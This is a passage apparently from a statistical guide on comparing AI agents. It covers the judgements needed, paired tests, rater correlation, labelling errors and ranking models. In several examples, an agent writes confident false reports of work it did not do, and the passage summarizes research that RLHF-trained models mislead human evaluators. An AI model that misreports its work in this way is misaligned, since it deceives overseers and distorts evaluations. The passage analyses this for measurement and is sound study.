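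The preference margin, δ, is the distance of the true win rate from one half. With n independent decisive judgements between closely matched agents, the standard error of the observed win rate is about 0.5/√n. At 5% significance, the observed rate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. If the true rate were exactly on that line, the observed rate would cross it only half the time. For 90% power, the true rate has to be another 1.28 standard errors further out. So δ must equal (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n, and solving for n gives

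n ≈ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / (4δ²)

Here α is the significance level, 1 − β is the power, and the two z values are 1.96 and 1.28. With these values, the formula becomes 2.63/δ².

| True win rate | Margin δ | Judgements for 80% power | Judgements for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 31 | 42 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 87 | 117 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 545 | 731 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,052 |
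| 52% | 0.02 | 4,905 | 6,575 |

Halving the margin over 50% quadruples the number of judgements needed. At GDPval's pace of over an hour per comparison, the 731 judgements needed to detect a 56% win rate would take experts more than 700 hours. The formula is a good approximation. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether models favour their own answers, calculated that it needed 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate, and the formula gives 117. All these counts assume correct labels, and labelling errors would raise them.

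*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), the source of the 731 example, advises running a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements and putting the observed margin into the formula. The pilot in the example has 50 judgements and a win rate of 56%, but, as with the 50 comparisons in *StableToolBench*, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. If it is 70%, fewer than 70 judgements are enough to tell the agents apart, and if it is 50%, no number is enough. A pilot this small can show that one agent is far ahead, but it can't show how many judgements a close comparison needs. It is safer to decide beforehand on the smallest lead that would change the choice of agent, and to calculate the number of judgements from that.

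### How close real comparisons are

Lee applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median margin was 0.32, which takes 26 votes to detect. But six pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less, with a median of 0.072, which takes about 500 votes to detect.

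With 34 pairs, the share of close ones could plausibly be from 8% to 34%. The large median margin is also a poor guide for choosing between two leading agents, because it corresponds to a win rate of 82%, and buyers rarely need a study to choose between agents that far apart. Lee suggests that pairs with a clear winner tended to attract more votes.

BigCodeArena is closer to agents' work because voters can run the code the models write. Of its 66 model pairs, 27 (41%) had margins of 0.10 or less. The median margin among those 27 was 0.049, which would take about 1,100 judgements to detect by the formula, although Lee gives 1,364. The 41% is rough because some pairs had as few as ten decisive votes. With ten votes, a model with a true win rate of 65% will show a win rate from 40% to 60% in 46% of samples, and two equal models will fall outside that range in 34%.

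Ties increase the number of comparisons needed. Voters called a tie in 11.4% of comparisons for the median well-sampled Arena pair, and in 21.1% for the median close pair. At the higher rate, it takes about 926 comparisons to get 731 decisive judgements.

When two agents are closely matched, detecting which is ahead takes about the same number of judgements whether ties are discarded or counted as half a win each. Lee discards them and argues that counting them as half-wins would require more judgements, because it shrinks the margin. At a 21.1% tie rate, for example, a 56% win rate becomes 54.7%, which raises the formula's result to about 1,170 comparisons. But that formula assumes that every judgement is a win or a loss. Half-wins also make the scores less variable, which almost exactly offsets the smaller margin. With the right variance, the required number is again about 926.

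### Can better-chosen tasks save judgements?

Dividing judgements evenly across kinds of task might be inefficient if raters' preferences are much stronger on some kinds than on others. Lee tested a two-stage plan that collects a few judgements on every kind of prompt, then collects the rest on the kinds with the largest margins.

The plan helps only if a few kinds of prompt account for most of the difference between the models. Lee proves that when the difference is spread widely, no plan can do much better in the worst case than giving each kind its natural share of the judgements. In a replay of existing votes, the two-stage plan didn't raise average power on Chatbot Arena. On MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of questions with several human judgements each, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%. Both figures are low, and a gain that small would rarely change a conclusion.

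Concentrating on the most revealing tasks also changes what the study measures. Suppose agent A is much better at multi-leg itineraries and agent B is slightly better at everything else. The two-stage plan would soon show a preference for A, even if most travellers would be better off with B. To estimate the overall win rate, researchers would have to keep judging ordinary requests and weight each kind of request by how often it occurs.

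Lee also argues that curated questions make models easier to separate, because preferences vary less from one question to the next. For the typical pair of models, the variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as high on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. However, margins were also smaller on MT-Bench, both at the median (0.285 against 0.321) and at the tenth percentile (0.047 against 0.082). These figures don't show that curation reliably reduces the number of judgements needed.

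### Pass rates and shared tasks

For pass rates, the same reasoning applies to the difference between two proportions. If each agent attempts its own set of tasks, the number of tasks per agent is

n ≈ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

At 80% power, the squared term is 7.85. Telling 60% from 65% takes n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 1,470 tasks for each agent. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calculated that telling 50% from 57% takes 796 observations per condition, and this formula gives 793 for the same comparison.

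The agents can usually attempt the same tasks, which reduces the number of attempts needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each task and averaging these differences. A task that both agents pass or both fail has a difference of zero. If the verdicts differ on a share d of the tasks, the variance of the differences is d − (p_A − p_B)², which replaces the term in square brackets above. With d = 20%, n = 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 620 shared tasks. That is 1,240 attempts instead of 2,940.

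Sharing tasks saves more when the two agents tend to succeed and fail together. If their results were independent, the verdicts would differ on 47% of tasks and sharing tasks would save nothing. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and agents with similar scores and found that the variance of the paired difference was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's pass rate. At a pass rate of 60%, the verdicts would then differ on about 24% of tasks, which would raise the 620 tasks needed to about 750.

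Wang's result also gives a rule of thumb for published scores, which is that the standard error of the paired difference is roughly the standard error of either agent's own score. With one run per agent on 500 tasks, an agent that passes half of them has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points wouldn't be significant.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, published in 1947, applies this idea to pass labels. It discards every task that both agents passed or both failed. If the agents are equally good, each remaining task is equally likely to favour either one.

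In the flight example where B won most of the preference comparisons, only A passed 17 of the requests and only B passed 10. The version of the test in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* is

χ² = (|n_A − n_B| − 1)² / (n_A + n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the requests that only A or only B passed. Here it gives (7 − 1)² / 27 = 1.33, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at 5%. The p-value is 0.25, which means that two equally good agents would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. A would have needed to win 20 of the 27 requests for a significant lead.

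If the long-run rates were 62% and 55%, and the verdicts on the two agents differed for 27% of requests, a study would need about 425 shared requests to have 80% power to detect the difference. If each agent were given a separate set of requests, the study would need about 775 per agent.

### Why nine labels on one task are not nine tasks

When tasks are expensive to write, teams often run each agent several times on the same tasks and have several raters label each run, as GDPval did with its nine gradings per task. This averages out chance differences between runs and between raters, but it can't make up for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

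For an agent that passes 60% of its attempts, the variance of a single label is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose that 0.12 of this comes from differences between tasks, 0.08 from differences between runs of the same task, and 0.04 from raters who disagree about the same run. With n tasks, R runs of each task and K raters per run, the standard error of the pass rate is

√[(0.12 + 0.08/R + 0.04/(RK)) / n]

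| Tasks | Runs per task | Raters per run | Labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 1 | 1 | 220 | 3.3 points |
| 220 | 1 | 3 | 660 | 3.1 points |
| 220 | 3 | 1 | 660 | 2.7 points |
| 220 | 3 | 3 | 1,980 | 2.6 points |
| 660 | 1 | 1 | 660 | 1.9 points |
| 1,980 | 1 | 1 | 1,980 | 1.1 points |

Nine labels per task reduce the standard error only from 3.3 to 2.6 points. Even an unlimited number of labels on the same 220 tasks would leave it at 2.3. Treating the 1,980 labels as independent would give √(0.24 / 1,980), or 1.1 points, which would be correct only if each label came from a different task.

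The table also shows where to spend a limited budget. The best use of 660 labels is 660 different tasks. If there are only 220 tasks, three runs with one rater each are better than one run with three raters, and adding two more raters to every run triples the labelling bill for a gain of 0.1 points. (Those extra raters may still be worthwhile for measuring agreement or catching mistakes.)

Extra runs help more when comparing two agents on the same tasks. A hard task usually lowers both agents' scores, so taking the difference cancels much of the variation between tasks but not the variation between runs. If pairing removed three quarters of the task variance in this example, nine labels per task would reduce the standard error of the difference from 3.7 to 2.4 points, a larger relative gain than for one agent's score. Wang found that runs usually contribute more than tasks to the variance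 of a paired difference. In a hypothetical example from Miller with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Using the wrong formula for the standard error makes a large difference in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. A search agent built on GPT-5 attempted the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a test for AI assistants, 64 times each and succeeded 44.2% of the time. The paper's formula divides by the total number of runs, 1,664, which gives a standard error of 1.2 points. But the paper also estimates that about 63% of the variance came from differences between questions, which implies a standard error of about 7.8 points for new questions of the same kind. The agent's pass rate could therefore be well below 35% or above 50% on another 26 questions of the same difficulty.

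Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of their 500 coding tasks they needed to detect an improvement, counting only the variation between runs. At 80% power and typical variation, they needed nine runs per agent to detect a gain of two points and 36 to detect a gain of one point. Because the calculation leaves out variation between tasks, the other agent might still do better on a different set of 500 tasks, even after 36 runs.

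### Calculating an honest interval

The simplest remedy is to average all the labels on a task and treat the average as one observation. Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *SpatialBench* for agents that analyse biological data, with three automatically graded runs on each of 146 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% (interval 31.3% to 45.4%) and GPT-5.2 scored 34.0% (interval 27.6% to 40.5%). Treating each model's 438 runs as independent would have made the intervals about a third narrower.

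Overlapping intervals don't settle the comparison, because they don't account for both models having attempted the same tasks. The right test uses the difference between the models' scores on each task. Here, those scores would need a correlation of about 0.8 across tasks for a gap of 4.3 points to be significant.

Another method is to resample whole tasks, as for kappa, keeping all of each task's runs and ratings together, and recalculate the difference between the agents each time. Wang shows that when each agent has one pass label per task, this gives nearly the same answer as a coin-toss test on the tasks where the agents' labels differ.

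Tasks can also be related to each other. A set of 100 flight requests may be only 20 itineraries, each worded in five ways, and an agent that can't handle one itinerary will probably fail all five versions. To account for this, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resampled each question together with all its paraphrases. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can do the same with any group of related items.

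Miller uses a formula instead, the clustered standard error:

SE² = SE²_independent + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks i and j in the same group, s_i is the score on task i, and s̄ is the average score. If tasks in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so a confidence interval that ignored the grouping would have been about a third as wide as it should have been.

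### When a few raters label everything

Labels can also be correlated because they come from the same rater. For example, a rater who likes brief reports may favour agent A more than other raters do. Suppose each rater has a personal win rate for agent A, and these rates vary around the average with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The correlation between two judgements by the same rater is then 0.05² / 0.25, or 0.01.

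If labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.01, n of them are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.01) independent labels, which is never more than 100. Three raters can therefore provide the equivalent of at most 300 independent labels, which is too few to detect a 56% win rate, since that takes 731. Eight raters would need to make about 8,400 judgements between them to reach 731, and twenty raters would need about 1,140, or 57 each.

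In a similar calculation, Lee assumes that all judgements share a correlation of 0.001 and finds that a 55% win rate becomes practically impossible to detect with 90% power. Lee considers such correlation unimportant for Chatbot Arena because allowing for repeated prompts barely changed the standard errors. But nearly every prompt in the data appeared only once per pair, and the check did not group votes by voter, so it is little evidence that a team employing three experts can ignore correlation.

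Pandita, Welty and colleagues tested the effect with human ratings and simulated systems in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026). One of their datasets has 350 conversations, each labelled for safety by the same 123 people. They simulated one system that matched the human labels and a slightly worse one, then checked how strongly the data separated the two. With 5,000 labels, the best design gave a p-value of 0.019 when they sampled raters separately for each conversation, but 0.045 when they kept the same raters across all conversations. In another dataset, where people had labelled comments in batches of 20, keeping the batches together raised the number of labels needed from 500 to 2,500 on some measures.

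The first of these methods resembles what most analyses do now, and it makes evidence look stronger than it is. The better method resamples raters as well as tasks, but it can't make a study with three raters reliable, because three people tell us very little about how much raters in general vary.

If every rater assigns pass labels to both agents, a lenient rater raises both pass rates by similar amounts, and the difference between them hardly changes. If one rater labels A's attempts and another labels B's, the study can't distinguish a better agent from a more lenient rater. Using the same raters for both agents doesn't remove the bias of a rater who prefers one agent's way of working.

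Automatic graders have the same weakness. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they ignored the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions. On Chatbot Arena data, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value less often as the sample grew, because more data narrowed the intervals without correcting the error, as happens with one lenient rater.

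### "No significant difference" is not a draw

A study that finds no difference between two agents may have been too small to detect one. In the flight example, McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.25, and the paired 95% interval for A's lead ran from −3 to 17 points. The agents might be equally good, or A might complete 17 more requests in every hundred, so the study doesn't show that they are equivalent.

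Researchers who want to show that two agents are practically equal must first set limits on how large a difference they would ignore. They can then run an equivalence test, which succeeds only if the whole confidence interval for the difference (usually a 90% interval) lies within those limits. *A Calibrated Instrument* fixes its limits in advance so that no one can choose them to suit the result.

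Suppose a buyer would ignore a difference of up to 5 points. With 100 shared tasks and differing verdicts on 27% of them, the 90% interval extends about 8.5 points either side of the observed difference, so it can't fit within 5 points of zero even if both agents pass the same number of tasks. If the agents really are equal and their verdicts differ on 20% of tasks, the buyer needs about 685 shared tasks for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within 5 points. This is slightly more than the number needed to detect a 5-point lead.

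*PieArena* (2026), which tests agents in negotiations, found no significant difference between a language model agent and human negotiators in a hiring scenario with a balanced sample of 40. The study could reliably detect a difference of 0.465 standard deviations, and the observed difference was 0.186. A large gap is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

*PieArena* also reports a Bayes factor of 3.1 in favour of equality, which means the data were about three times as likely if the two were equal as if they differed. Someone who began with even odds would then be about 76% confident that they were equal. The Bayes factor depends on which sizes of difference are assumed to be plausible, so this is moderate evidence at best.

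## What do labelling errors do to a measured difference?

Sample-size formulas usually assume that every label is correct. If raters sometimes pass failed attempts or fail successful ones, the measured gap between two agents differs from the real one. Errors that affect both agents alike shrink the measured gap, and a larger sample can make up for that. Errors that favour one agent can make the worse agent score higher, and a larger sample then makes the wrong result look more certain.

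### Equal errors shrink the gap

Two numbers describe a rater's errors on pass labels. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true successes that the rater passes, and specificity (Sp) is the share of true failures that the rater fails. An agent with a true pass rate of p then has an observed pass rate of

p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

The second term is the false passes. If Se and Sp are the same for both agents, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

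observed difference = (p_A − p_B)(Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose agent A truly completes 60% of its tasks and agent B 50%, and raters mislabel 10% of successes and 10% of failures. A's observed rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, and B's is still 50%, so the measured gap is 8 points instead of the true 10.

The number of tasks needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so it grows by a factor of about 1/0.8², or 1.56. If each agent attempts its own set of tasks, detecting the gap with 80% power takes about 385 tasks per agent with perfect labels and 605 with these errors.

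Comparisons on shared tasks suffer more. Sharing helps because the two agents' results match on most tasks, but random errors make some matching results look different. If the true verdicts differ on 20% of tasks, the labels will differ on about 31%. A study looking for a 5-point lead would then need about 1,500 shared tasks instead of 620, which is 2.4 times as many. (Separate sets would still be worse, at about 2,350 tasks per agent.)

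If the error rates are known, dividing the observed gap by Se + Sp − 1 undoes the shrinkage. It also divides the standard error by the same number, so the corrected gap is no more significant than the observed one.

### What disagreement implies about preferences

For preference labels, suppose every pair has a better attempt and raters pick the wrong one with probability e. The observed margin is then (1 − 2e)δ, where δ is the true margin. We can estimate e from how often two raters agree. If their errors are independent, raw agreement is (1 − e)² + e², as it is for pass labels, so

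1 − 2e = √(2 × agreement − 1)

| Agreement between two raters | Errors per rater | Share of the margin left | Growth in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3% | 89% | 1.25 times |
| 80% | 11.3% | 77% | 1.7 times |
| 71% | 17.6% | 65% | 2.4 times |
| 60% | 27.6% | 45% | 5 times |

The 71% row is close to the 70.8% agreement among GDPval's experts, although that figure gives half credit for ties. At 71% agreement, detecting a true win rate of 56% with 90% power takes about 1,740 judgements instead of 731.

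This adjustment applies only if 56% is the win rate that error-free raters would give. If the 56% comes from a pilot study with ordinary raters, their errors have already shrunk the margin, so 731 is the right number and multiplying it by 2.4 would count the errors twice.

The estimate of e will be too high if some disagreements reflect taste rather than error, and too low if the raters share mistakes.

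Even when all disagreement is random error, the effect on the measured margin depends on which pairs the errors fall on. Suppose half of the pairs are clear and raters always pick the better attempt, while the other half are close and raters pick the worse attempt 40% of the time. Two raters would agree on 76% of all pairs, and the formula would predict that 72% of the margin remains. If A's attempt is better in 60% of the clear pairs and 52% of the close ones, its true win rate is 56% and its observed rate is 55.2%, so 87% of the margin remains. If those two percentages are swapped, A's true win rate is still 56% but its observed rate is 52%, so only a third of the margin remains, even though the raters agree just as often.

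### Three opinions or three times as many tasks?

The obvious remedy for unreliable raters is to ask three and take the majority. If each is wrong 17.6% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or 8.2%. That leaves 84% of the margin instead of 65%. But each pair now costs three judgements. For the true win rate of 56%, the options are:

| Plan | Pairs of attempts | Judgements |
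|---|---|---|
| One rater per pair | 1,740 | 1,740 |
| Two raters, and a third if they disagree | 1,050 | 2,400 |
| Three raters per pair | 1,050 | 3,140 |

Using one rater per pair requires the fewest judgements but the most agent runs. Using three raters per pair becomes cheaper once a new pair, including writing the task and running both agents, costs more than about two judgements. Using two raters, with a third only when they disagree, becomes cheaper once a new pair costs about as much as one judgement. An expert comparison on GDPval's tasks takes over an hour, so extra runs on existing tasks probably cost little compared with the grading. Writing a new task of that kind could easily cost more than two judgements.

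Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Don't Label Twice*. They compared two classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories, using labels from people who sometimes make mistakes. When the classifiers disagree on an item, the one that matches the label scores, much as the preferred agent does in a pairwise comparison. With a large enough labelling budget, labelling many items once each gives the best chance of finding the better classifier. The proof covers only large budgets, but in a numerical search over nearly five billion settings, single labels were consistently best for small budgets too.

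Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) give the same advice in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, based on real ratings. They had professional translators produce nearly 140,000 ratings of short translated passages, then simulated repeated studies by drawing subsets of those ratings. With a fixed number of ratings, they recommend rating each translation once and covering more documents, although they warn that other tasks may have different patterns of error. They also strongly recommend having the same rater judge all systems' translations of a document.

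*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) gives nearly the opposite advice. In its simulations, the best use of a fixed budget was sometimes to collect as many as 100 responses per item. The two results seem to apply to different questions. Dorner and Hardt assume that each item has one correct label, whereas the simulations compare models with the varied responses of a whole population, and a single response gives little information about how opinions vary. The later simulations by Pandita and colleagues fit this explanation. For comments labelled for toxicity, one rater per comment worked best for measuring accuracy. For conversations labelled for safety, the best number of raters per conversation was 40 for accuracy and up to 100 for measures of the full spread of opinion.

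So one rater per attempt is a sensible default when the question is whether a flight was changed. Dorner and Hardt still suggest collecting several labels on a small initial sample to check that the instructions are clear. They list other exceptions to their rule, including studies that need each system's exact accuracy rather than just their ranking, and errors that favour the worse system.

That last exception matters a good deal for agents. Suppose that, of 100 flight requests, A alone completed 17 and B alone completed 10. When only A succeeded, raters pick A 70% of the time, because B's false report is persuasive. When only B succeeded, they pick B 90% of the time. With one rater per request, A gets 12.9 of these 27 votes on average and B gets 14.1, so collecting single votes on more requests would make B's false lead look more convincing. If a majority of five raters decides each request,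 A leads 14.3 to 12.7 on average.

Taking the majority vote helps here only because each rater is more likely to be right than wrong on every request. If B's report instead misled every rater on 30% of those requests and no rater on the rest, five raters would do no better than one.

### Estimating errors without an answer key

A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model that estimates how reliable each rater is without knowing any of the right answers. They designed it to recover patients' true responses from several recorded answers. It has since become a standard tool for combining labels from crowd workers.

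The Dawid–Skene model gives each rater a separate sensitivity and specificity. The usual way to fit it starts by treating the majority label on each attempt as the truth. It compares each rater with those provisional answers to estimate the rater's error rates, then uses the error rates to calculate the probability that each attempt really succeeded:

P(success | labels) = p·L₁ / [p·L₁ + (1 − p)·L₀]

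Here p is the estimated overall pass rate, L₁ is the probability of these labels if the attempt succeeded, and L₀ is the probability of these labels if it failed. The new probabilities replace the provisional answers, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose half of all attempts succeed. One careful rater has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and two lenient raters each have a sensitivity of 90% but a specificity of only 60%. The careful rater fails an attempt and the lenient two pass it. The probability of these three labels is L₁ = 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0405 if the attempt succeeded and L₀ = 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if it failed. The probability that the attempt succeeded is therefore only 21%, even though the majority label is a pass.

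A study can estimate raters' error rates without an answer key by using the pattern of agreement among the raters. Three raters can label an attempt in eight ways, which gives seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the pass rate. Two raters give only three frequencies for five unknowns, so a study can't use the basic model to tell which of them is the lenient one without further assumptions. Even with three raters, the model has to assume that raters are mostly better than chance, because otherwise it could swap the meanings of pass and fail.

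In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) adapted the model to scoring AI systems. A conventional analysis would turn the 21% above into a fail, but they give the agent 0.21 of a pass and average these credits over its attempts. They argue that this makes rankings less sensitive to which raters took part, because one vote can no longer flip an attempt from 0 to 1.

They prove that, if their model describes the raters correctly and there are enough items, dropping some raters will leave the ranking unchanged. The unchanged ranking can still be wrong. None of their four real datasets contains agents using tools, and in one the two "agents" are summarising systems that worked on different collections of news articles.

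The model's assumptions are also doubtful for agents' work. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies independent errors as the key assumption. If three raters all read only the agent's closing message, they will pass the same failed attempts, and their agreement will raise the model's estimate of the probability that they are right. The model also assumes that all successes are equally easy to recognise, and that all failures are equally easy to spot. GLAD, an extension described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), relaxes this assumption of equal difficulty by giving each rater an ability α and each item an ease β. A rater labels the item correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). A rater with an ability of 2 is therefore right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, and 60% of the time on one with an ease of 0.2.

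### When raters are easier on one agent

Suppose agent A truly completes 60% of its tasks and agent B completes 55%. Raters correctly pass 95% of both agents' successes. They wrongly pass 2% of A's failures but 20% of B's, because B writes confident reports about work it hasn't done.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 55% |
| Successes that raters pass | 57.0% of tasks | 52.3% of tasks |
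| Failures that raters pass | 0.8% of tasks | 9.0% of tasks |
| Observed pass rate | 57.8% | 61.3% |

B now leads by 3.5 points. The order flips once raters wrongly pass more than about 12% of B's failures.

Correcting both agents' scores with the same error rates cannot restore the correct order, because the agent with the higher observed score always gets the higher corrected score. Across both agents, the raters wrongly passed 11.5% of failures. Correcting both scores with that figure gives 55.4% for A and 59.6% for B, which makes B's false lead slightly larger.

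The basic Dawid–Skene model has this weakness too. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the model assumes a rater's behaviour is constant and depends on an item only through its true label, so it cannot represent a rater who judges A's failures more harshly than B's. Fitting the model separately to each agent's attempts would help if the raters' errors were independent, but not if B's reports misled all of them.

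There is some evidence that raters' errors can differ this much between models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from small models before and after RLHF, which trains a model by rewarding output people are likely to approve. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They wrongly approved 29.6% of the faulty programs written before RLHF and 47.9% of those written after it. In one of the question-answering tests, they wrongly approved 41.0% of the incorrect answers before RLHF and 65.1% after. Wen and colleagues counted only questions that both versions got wrong, so the later version's failures weren't simply on harder questions.

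Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points from the first model to the second, while the share of correct programs barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the second model's programs, but these were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed all of the evaluators' own tests.

A critique on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with how Wen and colleagues trained the models. For example, the training software cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. When the critics fixed this and made other changes in one question-answering setting, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw its reward rise while its accuracy fell.

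The critics make a good case that ordinary training needn't produce such misleading models. But they didn't repeat the human evaluation, and they dispute how the second model became persuasive, not whether it persuaded people. The evaluation is relevant to comparing agents because the same group of raters, under the same time limit, made far more mistakes about one model than about another. The models were small and weren't agents, so the effect may differ considerably in size for agents' work.

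Raters' error rates can also differ between agents when neither agent persuades them. If A's failures are mostly crashes and B's are nearly finished bookings with the wrong date, raters will miss more of B's failures. A stronger agent probably has more of these near misses, so labelling errors would exaggerate its lead. For example, two agents might have true pass rates of 60% and 50%, with raters correctly passing 95% of each agent's successes. If raters also wrongly pass 20% of the stronger agent's failures and 5% of the weaker agent's, the observed rates are 65% and 50%, a gap of 15 points instead of 10.

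Changing the raters can shift the results as well. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied comparisons of six language models' answers, with each comparison labelled by two crowd workers and two experts. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' overall win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points. The order of the six models stayed the same, but Jha estimates that two of them, only 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping places. Some of these shifts may be due to chance or to one group making more random errors, so they aren't clear evidence that either group favours particular models.

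### Do errors reorder real agents?

The most detailed evidence on agents comes from automated tests, not human labels, but the same arithmetic applies. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examines the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Another team had rechecked the agents' passing patches with stricter tests, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passes. The share rejected ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents.

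The 17.7% is a share of passes, not of failures. If an agent has an official score of 78% and the stricter tests are right, about 14% of its attempts are false passes and 64% are real successes. The original tests would then have passed nearly 40% of the attempts that should have failed.

The rejection rates differed between agents by more than chance would explain. After allowing for chance, Dong and colleagues estimated the spread at about 2 points, which would move an official score of 78% by about 1.6 points. Neighbouring agents on the leaderboard are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

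Correcting the scores reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that hadn't been exactly tied. Dong and colleagues also deleted the same share of passes at random, and that reversed about 8 pairs too, with a 95% range from 4 to 11. The reversals are therefore not strong evidence that weak tests had put agents in the wrong order. The original order was never reliable, because the gaps between neighbours were so small that almost any disturbance of this size would have changed it.

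The correction did matter for larger differences. Before it, 23 of the 30 agents were statistically indistinguishable from the leader, and afterwards the leading group had only five. The analysis treats the stricter tests as correct, and Dong and colleagues had no per-agent data on good patches that the tests wrongly rejected.

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) compares automatic labels with those of the human experts who judged web agents for AgentRewardBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first among four agents on the experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranked first on labels from GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 18.0% of failures, and the benchmarks' own checking programs wrongly failed 42.3% of successes. Each of these two automatic sources reversed the experts' order for one of the six pairs of agents.

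Even by the experts' labels, Claude led GPT-4o by only 33.9% to 32.8%, or 30.0% to 27.6% when Huang weighted three types of task equally. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the change of winner could easily be the kind of noise that Dong and colleagues found between neighbours.

The scores that Lù and colleagues published for the same benchmark show a larger conflict. The experts scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL, while the checking programs scored it below. Huang's overall figures imply that the programs wrongly pass about 4% of failures. If the programs' error rates had been the same for both agents, the nine-point lead would have shrunk to about five points instead of reversing. Unless the reversal was due to chance, the programs' errors favoured Qwen2.5-VL over GPT-4o.

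Huang also tested the methods in simulations. In one, Huang set up two imaginary agents so that expert labels favoured one and weak labels favoured the other, and the proposed procedure flagged the conflict in all 300 runs. In another, scores from weak labels were off by 8.0 points on average, and by 1.4 points after Huang calibrated them against expert labels and adjusted for the mix of tasks. These results show that the methods work when their assumptions hold, but they can't show how often real leaderboards have this problem, and the real human labels cover only four agents.

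A developer can look for unequal errors by rechecking a random sample of each agent's passes with a better method, such as the airline's own records. In the example where B falsely led by 3.5 points, about 1 in 100 of A's passes and 15 in 100 of B's would turn out to be failures, so checking 100 passes from each agent would be enough to show that the labels favour B. Removing the estimated false passes would put A back in front by nearly 5 points, but the recheck alone would give that lead a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The developer would need to check more passes before relying on the new order.

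## How are pairwise votes turned into a ranking, and how stable is it?

An agent's win rate depends on which opponents it faced. Winning 45% of comparisons against strong agents may be a better record than winning 60% against weak ones. In a public arena, where visitors vote on pairs of agents, agents face different mixes of opponents. Most arenas therefore fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a single strength score and estimates all the scores jointly from the votes.

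### From votes to rating points

Under the model, the probability that raters prefer agent i to agent j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

where θ_i and θ_j are the two agents' strengths. Only the difference matters, so each arena can start its scale wherever it likes. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the actual votes most probable, which are those that maximise the log-likelihood

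Σ [y log P(i beats j) + (1 − y) log(1 − P(i beats j))]

The sum covers every vote, and y is 1 if i won and 0 if j won. At the maximum, each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

Suppose raters prefer A to B in 60 of 100 votes, and B to C in 60 of 100. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each pairing, and under the model, odds multiply along a chain. A's odds of beating C are therefore 2.25 to 1, a 69% chance, even though nobody has compared the two.

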